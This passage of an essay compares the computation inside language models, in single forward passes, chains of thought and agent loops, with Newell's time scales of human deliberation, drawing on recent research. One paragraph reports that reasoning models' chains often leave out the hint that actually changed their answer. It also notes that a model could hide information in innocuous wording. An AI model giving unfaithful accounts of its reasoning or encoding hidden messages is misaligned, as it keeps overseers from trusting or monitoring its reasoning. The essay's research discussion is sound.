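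To pass at a given length, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches, so seven steps is closer to the limit of the model's ability than to what it does reliably. When the problems got too long, the larger models mostly still found the correct branch but named a point too far along it. They seem to have started from the target, worked back towards the centre and run out of steps.

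These limits depend on training as well as design. Models trained on five-step puzzles could solve some with up to eight steps, although training directly on six, seven or eight steps did not work. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small models learned to look at least 15 steps ahead because their training mixed short puzzles with long ones. The layers could support a longer search than the models had found without that mix. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out their steps, the models easily handled twenty steps, the most that were tested.

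### More room without more depth

A model can also do more computation without more layers if it has more text to process. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats to improve (no-CoT) math performance*, had models answer relatively easy competition problems with no written reasoning. Opus 4.5 got 45% right, and 51% when the prompt ended with filler, such as a run of counting numbers. Models from before 2024 had shown no such benefit.

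Greenblatt found that rewording the instructions made almost no difference, which suggests that filler tokens help by giving the model room to work rather than by signalling that a careful answer is expected. Like pause tokens, the filler adds no serial steps, and the gain is modest. The person who writes the prompt decides how much filler there is, so a model given 300 filler tokens has the same extra room for an easy problem as for a hard one.

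### The limit in theory

Computer scientists have studied what a fixed number of layers can compute by treating a model as a circuit, which is a network of simple gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays fixed as the input gets longer and their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. These circuits use AND, OR, NOT and majority gates. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1.

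Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer, the standard design for language models, can compute only functions in TC⁰ if the number of bits it uses for each number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Roughly, each layer consists of sums and simple functions of them, and majority gates can add many such numbers in a fixed number of steps, so a circuit of fixed depth can compute a fixed stack of layers. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to far higher precision than anyone would use.

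Merrill and Sabharwal see this limit as a tradeoff for speed. Companies can train huge transformers because their design lets so much of the work happen in parallel, and TC⁰ contains exactly the problems that massive parallelism can solve in constant time. Merrill and Sabharwal expect any design that scales as well to face similar limits.

Multiplying two long numbers and sorting a list are both in TC⁰, but planning probably isn't. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), by Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind, cites a classic result about choosing a series of actions when each one changes the situation partly by chance. If widely believed but unproven conjectures hold, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general.

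The theorem concerns what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't settle whether an 80-layer model can plan a particular trip with twelve stops. For any fixed problem size, a shallow circuit could in principle solve the problem by storing a table of all the answers. The theorem doesn't rule out such a circuit, even though the table might need more gates than there are atoms on Earth.

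Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore tried to put numbers on real models. They allowed only gates that combine two numbers or apply a simple function to one. Adding up four numbers then takes two rounds, and adding up *n* numbers takes log₂ *n*. They counted the longest path through one forward pass of Google's Gemma 3 models. For the largest, with 27 billion weights, the upper bound was

depth ≤ 11,322 + 20 × log₂ *T*

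where *T* is the number of tokens in the context. At the maximum context of about 131,000 tokens, this gives 11,662 steps. At 1,024 tokens it gives 11,522. A text 128 times as long therefore adds only about 1% to the depth, although it adds enormously to the total work. The smallest of the four models they analysed, with a billion weights, has a bound of 4,490.

These counts are far higher than the 80 steps per pass we get by counting layers, because each multiplication now counts as a step. The choice of unit matters less when we compare models. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, found that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly over recent years. They quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If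 that is right, the large gains in ability since GPT-4 have not come mainly from longer chains of steps inside a pass. OpenAI has not published the number of layers, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

### Shortcuts

Many processes that people describe step by step don't need one layer per step, so a fixed depth limits a forward pass less than it would if they did. Suppose that a light is off and each instruction in a list of 1,000 says either "flip" or "leave". Following the list takes 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before. But we could also find the light's final state by counting the flips, since the light ends up on if the total is odd, and many people could count different parts of the list at the same time.

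The same trick works for any device with a small number of states, such as a turnstile or a traffic light. Each input has a table that lists the next state for each current state. Two consecutive tables combine into one that covers both inputs. So we can combine the 1,000 tables in pairs, then the 500 results in pairs, and so on. Ten rounds are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The order of the inputs still matters, but it doesn't matter which neighbours we combine first.

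Liu and colleagues proposed in 2022 that transformers learn shortcuts of this sort. In *What Do Language Models Model?*, the philosopher Klein (2025) uses this idea to argue that language models produce human-like text by very different means than people do. Klein holds that human language requires structures richer than an ordered list, and that the transformer's format supports a list at best. Klein calls the paper a draft and restricts the argument to simple models. I think the argument is better evidence that the two processes could differ than that they must.

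Lindsey and colleagues found something like a shortcut in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To add 36 and 59, the model worked out the rough size of the sum and, in parallel, its last digit, then combined the two to get 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. The pass could still be a deliberate act in Newell's sense, which doesn't require self-awareness. But we should not infer the steps inside a pass from the steps a person would take, or from the model's own account.

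The path-finding puzzle has a shortcut too. A model could look up each point's neighbour, then its neighbour's neighbour, doubling the distance each time, so that four rounds would cover 16 steps. The small model in Xu and colleagues' experiments appears to have learned to go back one link at a time instead, because its attention concentrated on the links between the target and the centre, in order, over successive layers. So a model may not learn a shortcut in training even if one exists, just as a limit on what any model can compute doesn't show how close a given model comes to it.

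Shortcuts also fail when the number of possible states is large. A table for a light switch has two rows, but a table for chess would need a row for every legal position, and combining tables that large is infeasible. Shortcuts therefore help least on tasks where each choice opens up many new situations, which are the tasks where we would most want deliberation.

### What later passes can use

The reuse test is whether later steps can build on the result. A pass produces a token and stores numbers from its layers, which attention can read during later passes. An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues shows that these numbers can encode a plan.

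"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the line break, so the model had candidate rhymes before it started the second line, rather than looking for one only at the end. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the words leading up to the rhyme, so that the line headed for "habit". The same intervention at any other token had no effect.

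In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers inserted a new target word at the line break, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. It usually changed the earlier words to fit the new ending, though some results were awkward, such as a shelf of books that was "vibrant and green". This is good evidence that one pass can select something that guides half a dozen later passes. The two candidate words are also better evidence for the comparison test than the choice between A and B, because neither word appeared in the prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and could not tell whether the model had failed to plan in the others or their tool had missed the planning.

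A small share of the model's attention components seem to do much of the work of carrying J-space patterns from one token to another. Gurnee and colleagues identified the 1% of components best at copying these patterns. Normally, a model could report a concept that the researchers had planted earlier in the text about 54% of the time, but with these components switched off, it did so only 9% of the time. Switching off the same number of other components did no harm.

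The space for such material is small. When a model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of the earlier ones at any point, however long the list became. Models may not plan very far ahead either. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) looked for signs of the final answer in a model's internal numbers while it was still writing out its reasoning. For simple tasks, the answer could sometimes be predicted from the early numbers. For tasks that combine several operations, the numbers were nearly useless for predicting it until the last one or two steps. A single pass can therefore plan a rhyme one line ahead but generally can't work out the solution to a long problem.

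### One cycle, not a train of thought

A single forward pass meets the access and reuse tests, sometimes meets the comparison test, and fails the continuation test. How much that failure matters depends on what we compare the pass with.

A person also can't reconsider within an act that lasts a tenth of a second, as the chess player's hard move showed. ACT-R's cycle is just as inflexible because it takes the matching rule with the highest utility, much as a language model can always write its most likely token. If we count the human act and the ACT-R cycle as deliberate, it would be odd to exclude a forward pass for the same inflexibility.

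Soar, the comparison Newell had in mind, is a harder standard for a forward pass to meet. Its cycle can run longer when there is more relevant knowledge, and it registers an impasse when that knowledge doesn't settle the matter. A forward pass has no such signal. When two tokens are equally likely, the software draws one at random and continues the text.

I think a pass that combines knowledge for the case at hand, as with Dallas or the rhyme, is best read as a deliberate act in Newell's sense, while a pass that continues routine text is closer to a reflex. Neither is deliberation in the ordinary sense. A language model comes closest to an impasse when it gives a high probability to a token that opens further reasoning, such as "Wait", and so leaves the question to later passes.

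## Whether deliberation happens in the chain of generated tokens

When a language model generates "Wait", every later forward pass takes the word as input, and the text that follows usually revisits something earlier. Any token commits the system in this way, because ordinary software never deletes a token and each new one makes some continuations more likely and others less likely. The single token is therefore an obvious place to look for a language model's choices.

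### Most tokens are close to certain

The sampling software makes part of the choice, though. If the model's knowledge leads it to give "so" a probability of 60% and "but" 40%, a random number then determines which word appears. Token boundaries are also arbitrary, because whether "uncertainty" takes one token or three depends on how the vocabulary was built, not on how hard the word was to choose.

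Most tokens also leave almost nothing to choose. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, measured the uncertainty before each token by its entropy:

*H* = −(sum of *pᵢ* × ln *pᵢ* over all tokens *i*)

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and about 0.69 when two are equally likely. Wang and colleagues collected over a million tokens from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, as it solved problems from the AIME, a competition for strong American school students. About half the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 99.9% for the top token. Only a fifth were above 0.672, about the entropy of a 60–40 choice between two tokens.

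The nearly certain tokens were mostly word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. The uncertain ones, which Wang and colleagues call forks, were often words that turn an argument or start a new line of thought, such as "however", "thus", "suppose" and "wait". To test whether forks matter more than other tokens, they varied the temperature. The software divides each token's score by the temperature before turning the scores into probabilities, so a low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Lowering the temperature only at the forks hurt AIME results much more than lowering it everywhere else. Raising it at the forks improved the results, while raising it elsewhere could make the model write nonsense.

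Training gave a similar result. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems whose answers a program can check, and training raises the probability of tokens that led to correct answers. When Wang and colleagues applied these adjustments only to the 20% of tokens where the model was most uncertain, the 8-billion-weight model learned about as well as when they applied them to every token. A 32-billion-weight model did better with the 20% than with every token, by about 8 percentage points on the 2024 AIME and 11 on the 2025 AIME. Each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so 11 points is about three problems.

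If one token in five is a fork, the example model with 70 billion weights reaches a fork about every 100 milliseconds on an H100, which matches Newell's figure for a deliberate act. The match is a coincidence of hardware, since the interval on Rubin is 16 milliseconds.

Not every fork is a choice between courses of action. Entropy measures how unsure the model is about the next word, and it can be high because "thus" and "so" would do equally well. To find out whether a choice made a difference, we have to see what would have happened if the model had chosen differently.

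### Sentences that change the answer

Researchers can do this for whole sentences by rerunning the model from the same point. In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan, Macar and colleagues took ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model solved between a quarter and three quarters of the time. They collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with solutions averaging 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

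For each sentence, they deleted it and everything after it, then let the model continue 100 times. They compared the resulting answers with those from 100 runs that kept the sentence. Often the model just wrote the same thing again in other words, so they counted only the runs in which the replacement had a different meaning. The measure of a sentence's importance was the KL divergence between the two sets of answers:

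importance = sum of *p*(*a*) × ln(*p*(*a*) ÷ *q*(*a*)) over all answers *a*

Here *p*(*a*) is the share of runs without the sentence that ended in answer *a*, and *q*(*a*) is the share with it. Suppose that 90% of the runs give a wrong answer without the sentence and 30% with it, and all the others give the right one. The importance is then about 0.79. If the sentence made no difference, it would be zero. (The percentages are invented.)

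Calculations made up about a third of all sentences but mattered relatively little on this measure. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, mattered most. Many calculations follow almost automatically from an earlier plan, so deleting one only makes the model write it again.

One of the problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model started towards 5 × 4 = 20. In sentence 12 it set out to check this, and in sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal. The share of reruns that ended correctly had been falling before sentence 13, which raised it sharply. The model got 419,430, worked out that this number needs 19 binary digits, and noticed the conflict with 20. It then rechecked its arithmetic and found that the first 6 is 0110 in binary, where the leading zero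 doesn't count.

Bogdan and colleagues confirmed some of these links inside the model by blocking attention to sentence 12. The strongest effects came around sentence 43, which points out the conflict, and sentence 66, which explains it. Some attention heads concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly those that plan, express doubt or check. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy more than switching off randomly chosen ones.

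The evidence comes mainly from 20 mathematics solutions by one model, and Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. Blocking attention also puts the model in a situation absent from its training. Rerunning the text avoids that weakness and gives good evidence that some sentences determine the direction of what follows.

The stretch in which the model worked out 419,430 was 14 sentences long, which the example model would take about 8.5 seconds to generate on an H100. The stretch resembles a unit task in function as well as duration, because the model started it for a purpose, completed it and used the result.

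### Following sixteen pointers

Written steps could guide a model without letting it compute anything it couldn't compute in one pass. Whether they let it compute more depends on the task.

Suppose that each of 20 boxes contains the number of another box. The model has to start at box 3 and follow the numbers 16 times. The route is

3, 14, 7, 19, 2, 11, 16, 5, 9, 20, 1, 13, 8, 17, 4, 12, 10

A model that writes down each number needs only one lookup per pass. Attention finds the place in the prompt that gives the contents of box 3, and the model writes 14. The next pass looks up box 14 and writes 7. If each number is one token, the sixteenth pass gives the answer, 10. The example model would take 16 × 80 = 1,280 serial steps and about a third of a second on an H100.

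Without writing, the model must fit everything into one pass. Going link by link would take 16 lookups in sequence, more than the models managed in Xu and colleagues' path-finding puzzle. The doubling shortcut is faster. In the first round, the model works out where two steps lead from every box, including:

3 → 7, 7 → 2, 2 → 16, 16 → 9, 9 → 1, 1 → 8, 8 → 4, 4 → 10

In the second round, it combines these pairs to get the results of four steps: 3 → 2, 2 → 9, 9 → 8 and 8 → 10. The third round gives the results of eight steps, 3 → 9 and 9 → 10, and the fourth gives the result of all sixteen, 3 → 10.

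For a closely related task, *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) contains a proof that a transformer can follow *k* pointers with this many layers:

layers = ⌊log₂ *k*⌋ + 2

That is 6 layers for 16 pointers and 9 for 160. The same work gives evidence, conditional on an unproven conjecture, that the number of layers has to grow with log *k* unless the model also gets much wider. Doubling takes more computation in total, because the model needs the results for all 20 boxes in every round, not only those on the route, but a graphics processor can do these lookups at the same time.

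An 80-layer model therefore has enough depth to follow 16 pointers without writing down each number, if training finds the doubling method. That method is hard to learn, and writing each number down lets the model use a procedure that is easy to learn instead.

### What written steps add in theory

For other tasks, no method fits into a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much more a transformer can compute as its chain of thought gets longer relative to its input.

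A transformer gains little if the number of tokens it writes grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem for which that many tokens help. If the number grows in proportion to the input's length, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, such as a turnstile, however long the sequence of events. If the number may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in a time that also grows as a fixed power of the input's length.

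The proof has the transformer simulate a Turing machine, which moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each generated token represents one step of the machine. To compute the next step, the model has to find the last symbol written at the machine's current position. That position is the sum of the moves left and right, but attention computes averages. A sum of 3 becomes 3/10 at the tenth token and 3/50 at the fiftieth, so the same position is represented by different numbers at different points in the text.

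Merrill and Sabharwal solve this with layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales a list of numbers to a fixed overall magnitude. They apply it to a list built from the average, 3/50, and 1/50. Both numbers shrink by the same factor as the text gets longer, so the rescaled list depends only on the 3. Attention can then match any two tokens at which the machine was in the same position.

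This result shows that suitable weights exist, though not that training would find them. It assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight change to the standard design. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for as many passes as some of these problems need is probably impractical.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked the reverse question of what a trained transformer can still do after its chain is removed. Their main test case uses the 60 rotations that turn an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces, back onto itself. The model reads a random sequence of these rotations and has to name the final orientation. The order of the rotations matters, so counting how often each one occurs is not enough. If a widely believed conjecture holds, then once the sequence is long enough, no circuit of fixed depth and reasonable size does better than guessing,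 which is right one time in 60.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to write the orientation after every rotation, and these models were always right, even for 128 rotations. When they replaced the finished chain with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Models trained without a chain could track about 8 rotations with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight. They evidently combined several rotations per layer, but each model failed beyond a certain length.

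Other results show how much depends on training. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations never did better than guessing, even though a pass can combine several rotations. When larger open models were given the same task in words, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time for four rotations with its full chain, and no model got above 3% without one. Four rotations should fit easily into a pass through dozens of layers, so the theorem can't explain this failure. The models had not learned to combine the rotations in one pass.

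### Erasing and shuffling the chain

Mathematics problems are closer to ordinary use, but nobody knows how well a fixed-depth circuit could do on them. He et al. let four open models finish their chains, edited the text, and then made the models answer immediately. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on a set of 500 problems. Qwen3-32B, the largest of the four, lost 82 points on the 2024 AIME.

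Shuffling the sentences of the finished chain changed accuracy by less than 5 points, while shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as erasing them all. The model had already written the chain in order before the sentences were shuffled, and one of those sentences usually stated the answer, so the model only had to find it in the last pass. The small effect of shuffling sentences therefore doesn't show that the order of the reasoning is unimportant.

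Cutting the chain short supports the same explanation. When Qwen3-32B had only the first half of its chain, it answered 33% of the 2024 AIME problems correctly, and in 38% that half already contained the answer. With three quarters of the chain, the figures were 60% and 68%. The answer therefore appears gradually as the model writes the chain. He et al. also prove that a finished chain must make the answer available in a single further pass, since only one pass remains, so a long calculation cannot happen in that pass.

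Bogdan and colleagues point out that making a model answer early can make an essential sentence look useless, because the model needs several further sentences to benefit from it. In the problem about binary digits, forcing early answers gave no sign that sentence 13 was important. Erasing a chain provides good evidence that its content matters, but rerunning the model is better for finding which parts matter.

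### Chains that leave out the real reason

A chain can be necessary for an answer and still be an inaccurate account of what led to it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular option. When a hint changed a model's answer, it appeared in the chain only about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In the other cases, the chain contained different reasons for the new answer.

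A model can take a hint in a single pass, so it does not need the chain for that. Hiding a reason is harder when the reasoning requires many steps, because later passes can use a result only if earlier ones stored it somewhere. But the theorems of He and colleagues don't require the text to be honest or even readable. A model could in principle write ordinary-looking sentences whose wording encodes information that no reader would notice.

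These findings weaken any claim about deliberation that relies on what a chain appears to mean. They have less effect on the claim that a chain contributes to the answer, because researchers can test that by changing the chain's text and checking whether the answer changes.

### How long models think

If a model deliberates by writing out steps, it should write more of them for harder problems. Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared the length of reasoning models' chains with the time people took on the same problems. People took longer where models wrote longer chains, both across problems within a task and across kinds of task. This fits the idea that tokens are a model's counterpart to thinking time. But both measures would also rise together if they only reflected the number of steps a problem requires, so the match is weak evidence that people and models take the same steps.

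Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, asked whether models also spend their tokens sensibly. In their puzzle, two out of *N* variables determine an outcome by a known rule, and the model has to identify the two from a record of trials. We can think of the variables as switches and the outcome as a lamp. The number of possible pairs is

*N* × (*N* − 1) ÷ 2

which is 3 for three switches and 120 for sixteen. One method is to take each pair in turn and check it against all the trials. Another is to go through the trials and cross out every pair that doesn't fit.

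The models mostly checked pairs one by one when there were few switches and moved towards crossing out pairs as the number grew. They made this change less often, or hardly at all, when the lamp came on if exactly one of the two switches was on. Crossing out helps less under that rule. For example, if 8 of 16 switches are on and the lamp is lit, 64 of the 120 pairs remain possible, compared with 28 if both switches must be on.

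Hu and colleagues' evidence supports the claim that models change their method with the problem, although the number of pairs and trials accounted for only a modest part of the variation in method. Their own conclusion is stronger: that models balance the benefit of reasoning against the effort it takes, even though no one explicitly rewarded them for saving effort. The models wrote more text for larger puzzles, but a larger puzzle needs more text with either method, and they did not test whether a shorter chain would have done as well.

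Seconds also have a role in human thinking that tokens lack, because other people notice how long someone takes. In *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI*, Yang, Gudavalli and Hu (2026) had 150 people and several AI models play a card game in which partners could signal to each other only by how long they waited. The best models timed their cards much as people did and sometimes succeeded more often. But people adjusted to their partner's pace during the game, and none of the models seemed to do so efficiently.

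A more serious doubt comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple, who gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Chains got longer as the puzzles grew, but beyond a certain size, accuracy collapsed and the chains got shorter. Giving the models the solution procedure did not help much.

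Critics, including Alex Lawsen, replied that the test measured how much text a model can write without a mistake. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes

2ⁿ − 1 moves

which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens per move, the solution for fifteen discs would be longer than the models were allowed to write. Some of the larger versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution at all. When the critics asked for a short program that would print the moves, models could write one.

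Length alone also makes errors likely. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time completes the 1,023 moves for ten discs without a mistake in about 36% of attempts. Ten discs need only some 10,000 tokens, so the token limit can't explain every failure. The experiments are good evidence that these models were unreliable at carrying out a long routine step by step, but much weaker evidence about deliberation, because a person listing a thousand moves is mostly following a rule, and writing a program would be the more thoughtful response.

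### More training or more thinking

Newell's trade-off between preparation and deliberation has an exact counterpart in AI, because one can count the calculations used in training and in answering. Andy Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in programs that play the board game Hex. A program trained with ten times as much computation needed only about a fifteenth as much during play to reach the same strength.

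How well extra computation can substitute for a larger language model seems to depend on the difficulty of the question. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that extra computation while answering could make a small model outperform one about 14 times its size, but only on problems the small model already had a reasonable chance of solving. On the hardest problems, thinking longer helped very little.

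He and colleagues provide a newer comparison, although they did not design it for this purpose. Without a chain of generated tokens, the four open models solved between 13% and 33% of the 500 mathematics problems, and the largest did best. The chain added 52 to 60 percentage points at every size. Increasing the number of weights from 1.5 billion to 32 billion raised the score without a chain by about 20 points, but hardly changed how much the chain added. The models differ in more than size, so this is only a rough comparison.

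A company trains a model once, but the model uses computation to think every time someone asks a question. If Jones's rate applied to the example model with 70 billion weights, ten times the training would make every chain 15 times shorter. Training that model takes about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations and a 5,000-token chain takes about 7 × 10¹⁴, so the shorter chains would make up for the extra training after roughly 90 billion questions. The rate comes from a board game and could be quite different for language, but the calculation shows why a company might prefer more preparation for common questions and more deliberation for rare ones.

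For a task like the long sequences of rotations, He and colleagues prove that no training can compress the chain into a few tokens. *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* argues for extending reasoning over time instead of enlarging models. It reports no measurements, but the theory supports its argument for problems of this kind.

### Fast and slow thinking

Many writers liken answering at once to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, intuitive thinking, and writing a chain to System 2, their name for slow, effortful thinking. In *A Proposal for a Language Model Based Cognitive Architecture*, Knowles, Witbrock and colleagues (2023) compared a language model's output to a thought that pops into someone's mind. They argued that chain-of-thought prompting did not change this, because the model could not take back a token or weigh different strategies. They proposed surrounding the model with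 a working memory and separate modules for memories, thoughts and actions.

This was a fair description of 2023 models, but it fits later ones less well. The model that corrected 20 to 19 could not delete the sentences that led to 20, but it rejected them.

Psychologists disagree about the distinction between the two systems. Knowles and colleagues mention doubts by Brendan Conway-Smith and Robert West and by Arie Kruglanski, who has argued for a single kind of process. A language model uses the same layers and weights to give a quick answer and to write 4,000 tokens of reasoning. The slow mode consists of many fast steps that build on one another, so a model can show both kinds of behaviour without having two systems.

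Slow thinking in people involves more than taking extra steps. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared about 170,000 solutions by 17 models with 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. People more often checked how they were doing and divided problems into nested parts. Models tended to go straight from the given facts towards a conclusion, especially on open-ended problems such as dilemmas. Prompts that laid out a more successful reasoning structure improved the models' results by up to 60% on complex problems, so the models were capable of better reasoning than they produced unprompted. The human sample is small, and what people say aloud is an incomplete record of their thinking.

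### Buckner's case for inner speech

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests that we see a language model as a counterpart to one human faculty, the inner speech with which people talk themselves through a problem. He thinks it is a mistake to ask whether the model by itself is intelligent or rational. A model trained only to predict text has learned from the words of millions of people, but it lacks lasting memories, stable goals and a perspective of its own. If you insult it, it replies angrily, but if you then delete the insult from its context, no trace of the quarrel remains.

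Buckner relies on a disagreement between two developmental psychologists about why young children often talk to themselves while they play. Jean Piaget regarded this as an immature form of conversation that children outgrow. Lev Vygotsky thought that it turns inward and becomes a tool for thinking. A child who recites a rhyme about rabbit ears while tying a shoelace uses the words to remember the order of the steps and stay focused on the laces. Buckner cites experiments in which adults had to repeat sentences while finding their bearings in a room. They got worse at combining the shape of the room with other clues, perhaps because the repetition occupied something they needed for the task.

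On this view, words help because they come one at a time and can refer to anything. They keep a plan in mind, direct attention, and give separate parts of the mind a common format. A model's output has some of the same properties. It is serial, slower than the computation within a forward pass, and available to any component that can read text.

One of Buckner's examples is Tree of Thoughts, a program that has a language model propose and rate several next steps, then explores the promising ones. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. With 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). GPT-4 solved 7.3% of the puzzles on its own and 74% inside the program. The program kept track of the alternatives and determined when to abandon one, so the deliberation happened in the program and model together.

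Newer reasoning models do part of this within a single chain, which reduces the need for a separate program. Buckner is still right that a chain differs from human inner speech. A person's inner words can prompt her to picture a room or move a hand, while a chain of thought normally goes back to the network that produced it. This difference matters for some tasks but not for the problem about binary digits, where the network had everything it needed.

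### Applying the four tests

The tests for a deliberate act give different results for a token, a sentence and a whole chain.

| Test | One token | One sentence | A chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Often | Usually | Yes |
| Comparison | Only at some forks | In some planning and doubting sentences | Yes, if rival options affect the answer |
| Continuation | No | Partly | Yes |
| Reuse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

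A token easily meets the reuse test because later forward passes read it. Like the forward pass that produced it, though, it fails the continuation test, because a model that needs more time can only write more tokens. The unit that deliberates is then larger than a token.

A sentence can pass the comparison test when it adopts one plan where the model might have adopted another. Continuation is marked "partly" because a sentence can grow or change direction before it ends, though reconsidering usually takes another sentence. Sentence 13, for example, works as a deliberate act in Newell's sense. It drew on the question and the doubt before it, and the rest of the solution depended on it.

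Only the chain of generated tokens can pass all four tests for deliberation in the ordinary sense. The model that found 19 binary digits had two answers, checked its work, and used the results to reject one. This took a few thousand tokens at most, or a minute or two on an H100.

A long chain can fail the comparison test even if it sounds thoughtful. If a model adopts the option in a hint and then writes a page of other reasons for it, the options' merits did not decide the answer. Even a good chain usually contains a stretch that doesn't affect the answer. Bogdan and colleagues left out the rest of each solution from the point where more than 98% of reruns gave the same answer, because by then the answer was settled and the model was only writing it up.

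## Agent episodes lasting hours, and groups of agents

A chain of thought usually ends within minutes, but an agent that keeps calling tools can work for hours, which puts its episode in Newell's rational band. Newell expected goals and knowledge to explain behaviour in that band better than the inner machinery does. Given an hour, a person can look things up, notice that a method is failing and try another, so two people with very different memories would do much the same thing if they had the same goal and information.

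If Newell was right, then as a system gets more time, its goals and knowledge should predict more of its behaviour, and it should be harder to tell from that behaviour what kind of machinery produced it. Agents are a good test because researchers can give different models the same goal and tools, run each for hours, and then start again from exactly the same point.

### How much the short scale matters to the long one

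Anderson examined the same issue for human learning and divided it into three theses. The decomposition thesis holds that what a student learns over 100 hours consists of many small pieces of knowledge, each learned in brief events. Some psychologists think instead that learning advances through sudden reorganisations, such as a flash of insight. The relevance thesis holds that teachers can improve long-term results by attending to what happens over short periods. The modelling thesis holds that a running computer model of the student is a way to do this.

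His evidence was strongest at about ten seconds. A course in one of his group's tutoring programs covered about 500 rules, such as "to prove two triangles congruent, try to prove that their corresponding parts are congruent". A student's progress on individual rules predicted how well she would do on a complex problem, such as writing a whole computer function. Students also learned better when the program chose problems that practised their weak rules.

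At the scale of tenths of a second, Anderson relied on eye movements. Students did not read about 40% of the tutor's messages. He and Scott Douglass built a version that tracked where students looked. If a student made an error and ignored the explanation for ten seconds, a voice told her to read it. Students using this version reached the same level 20% faster, though much of the gain may have come from reading more of the messages.

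The evidence on differences of roughly ten milliseconds was indirect. Lisa Haverty had seventh-grade students practise either the 17 or the 19 times table and then look for patterns in sequences such as 38, 57, 76. They solved 37% of the problems based on the table they had practised and 21% of the others. Nobody had yet used such small differences in recall speed to choose what a student should practise. Anderson therefore left the relevance thesis open at this scale and considered the modelling thesis established only at ten seconds.

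Haverty's result suggests how machinery can matter even in a task that takes minutes. Any of these students could presumably have worked out 19 × 3 on paper, but a student may never notice the pattern if the fact doesn't come to mind easily. The speed of recall therefore affects which knowledge a person uses. An AI agent has a similar weakness, because it can use a fact from earlier in its work only if the fact is in its context or the agent looks it up.

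### One round of an agent's work

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, describe an agent as a loop that repeats three steps:

action = policy(history)

result = environment(action)

new history = history + action + result

The language model is the policy, and the environment is whatever the tools act on. Suppose an agent has to find out why a program prints wrong invoice totals. In one round, the model might reason that the tax looks wrong and write a command to open the file that calculates it. The file's contents then become part of the history for the next round.

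The history can't grow forever, because a model's context has a maximum length. In the earlier example of a 300-round episode, each round produced 500 tokens of text. If each tool result adds another 500, the history reaches 200,000 tokens after 200 rounds. If that is the maximum, the software has to shorten the history with 100 rounds still to go. It can drop the oldest part or have the model write a summary to replace it. A 2,000-token summary would be 1% as long as the full history. If it leaves out that the agent has already ruled out the tax file, the agent may well check that file again.

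In the example, a round takes about 20 seconds on an H100, half for generating text and half for the tool. That is close to the length of Newell's unit task, but the loop looks more like Soar's decision cycle, which Newell placed at a tenth of a second. *Applying Cognitive Design Patterns to General LLM Agents* (Wray, Kirk and Laird, 2025) compares Soar's decision cycle with ReAct, an influential early method in which a model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. John Laird developed Soar with Newell.

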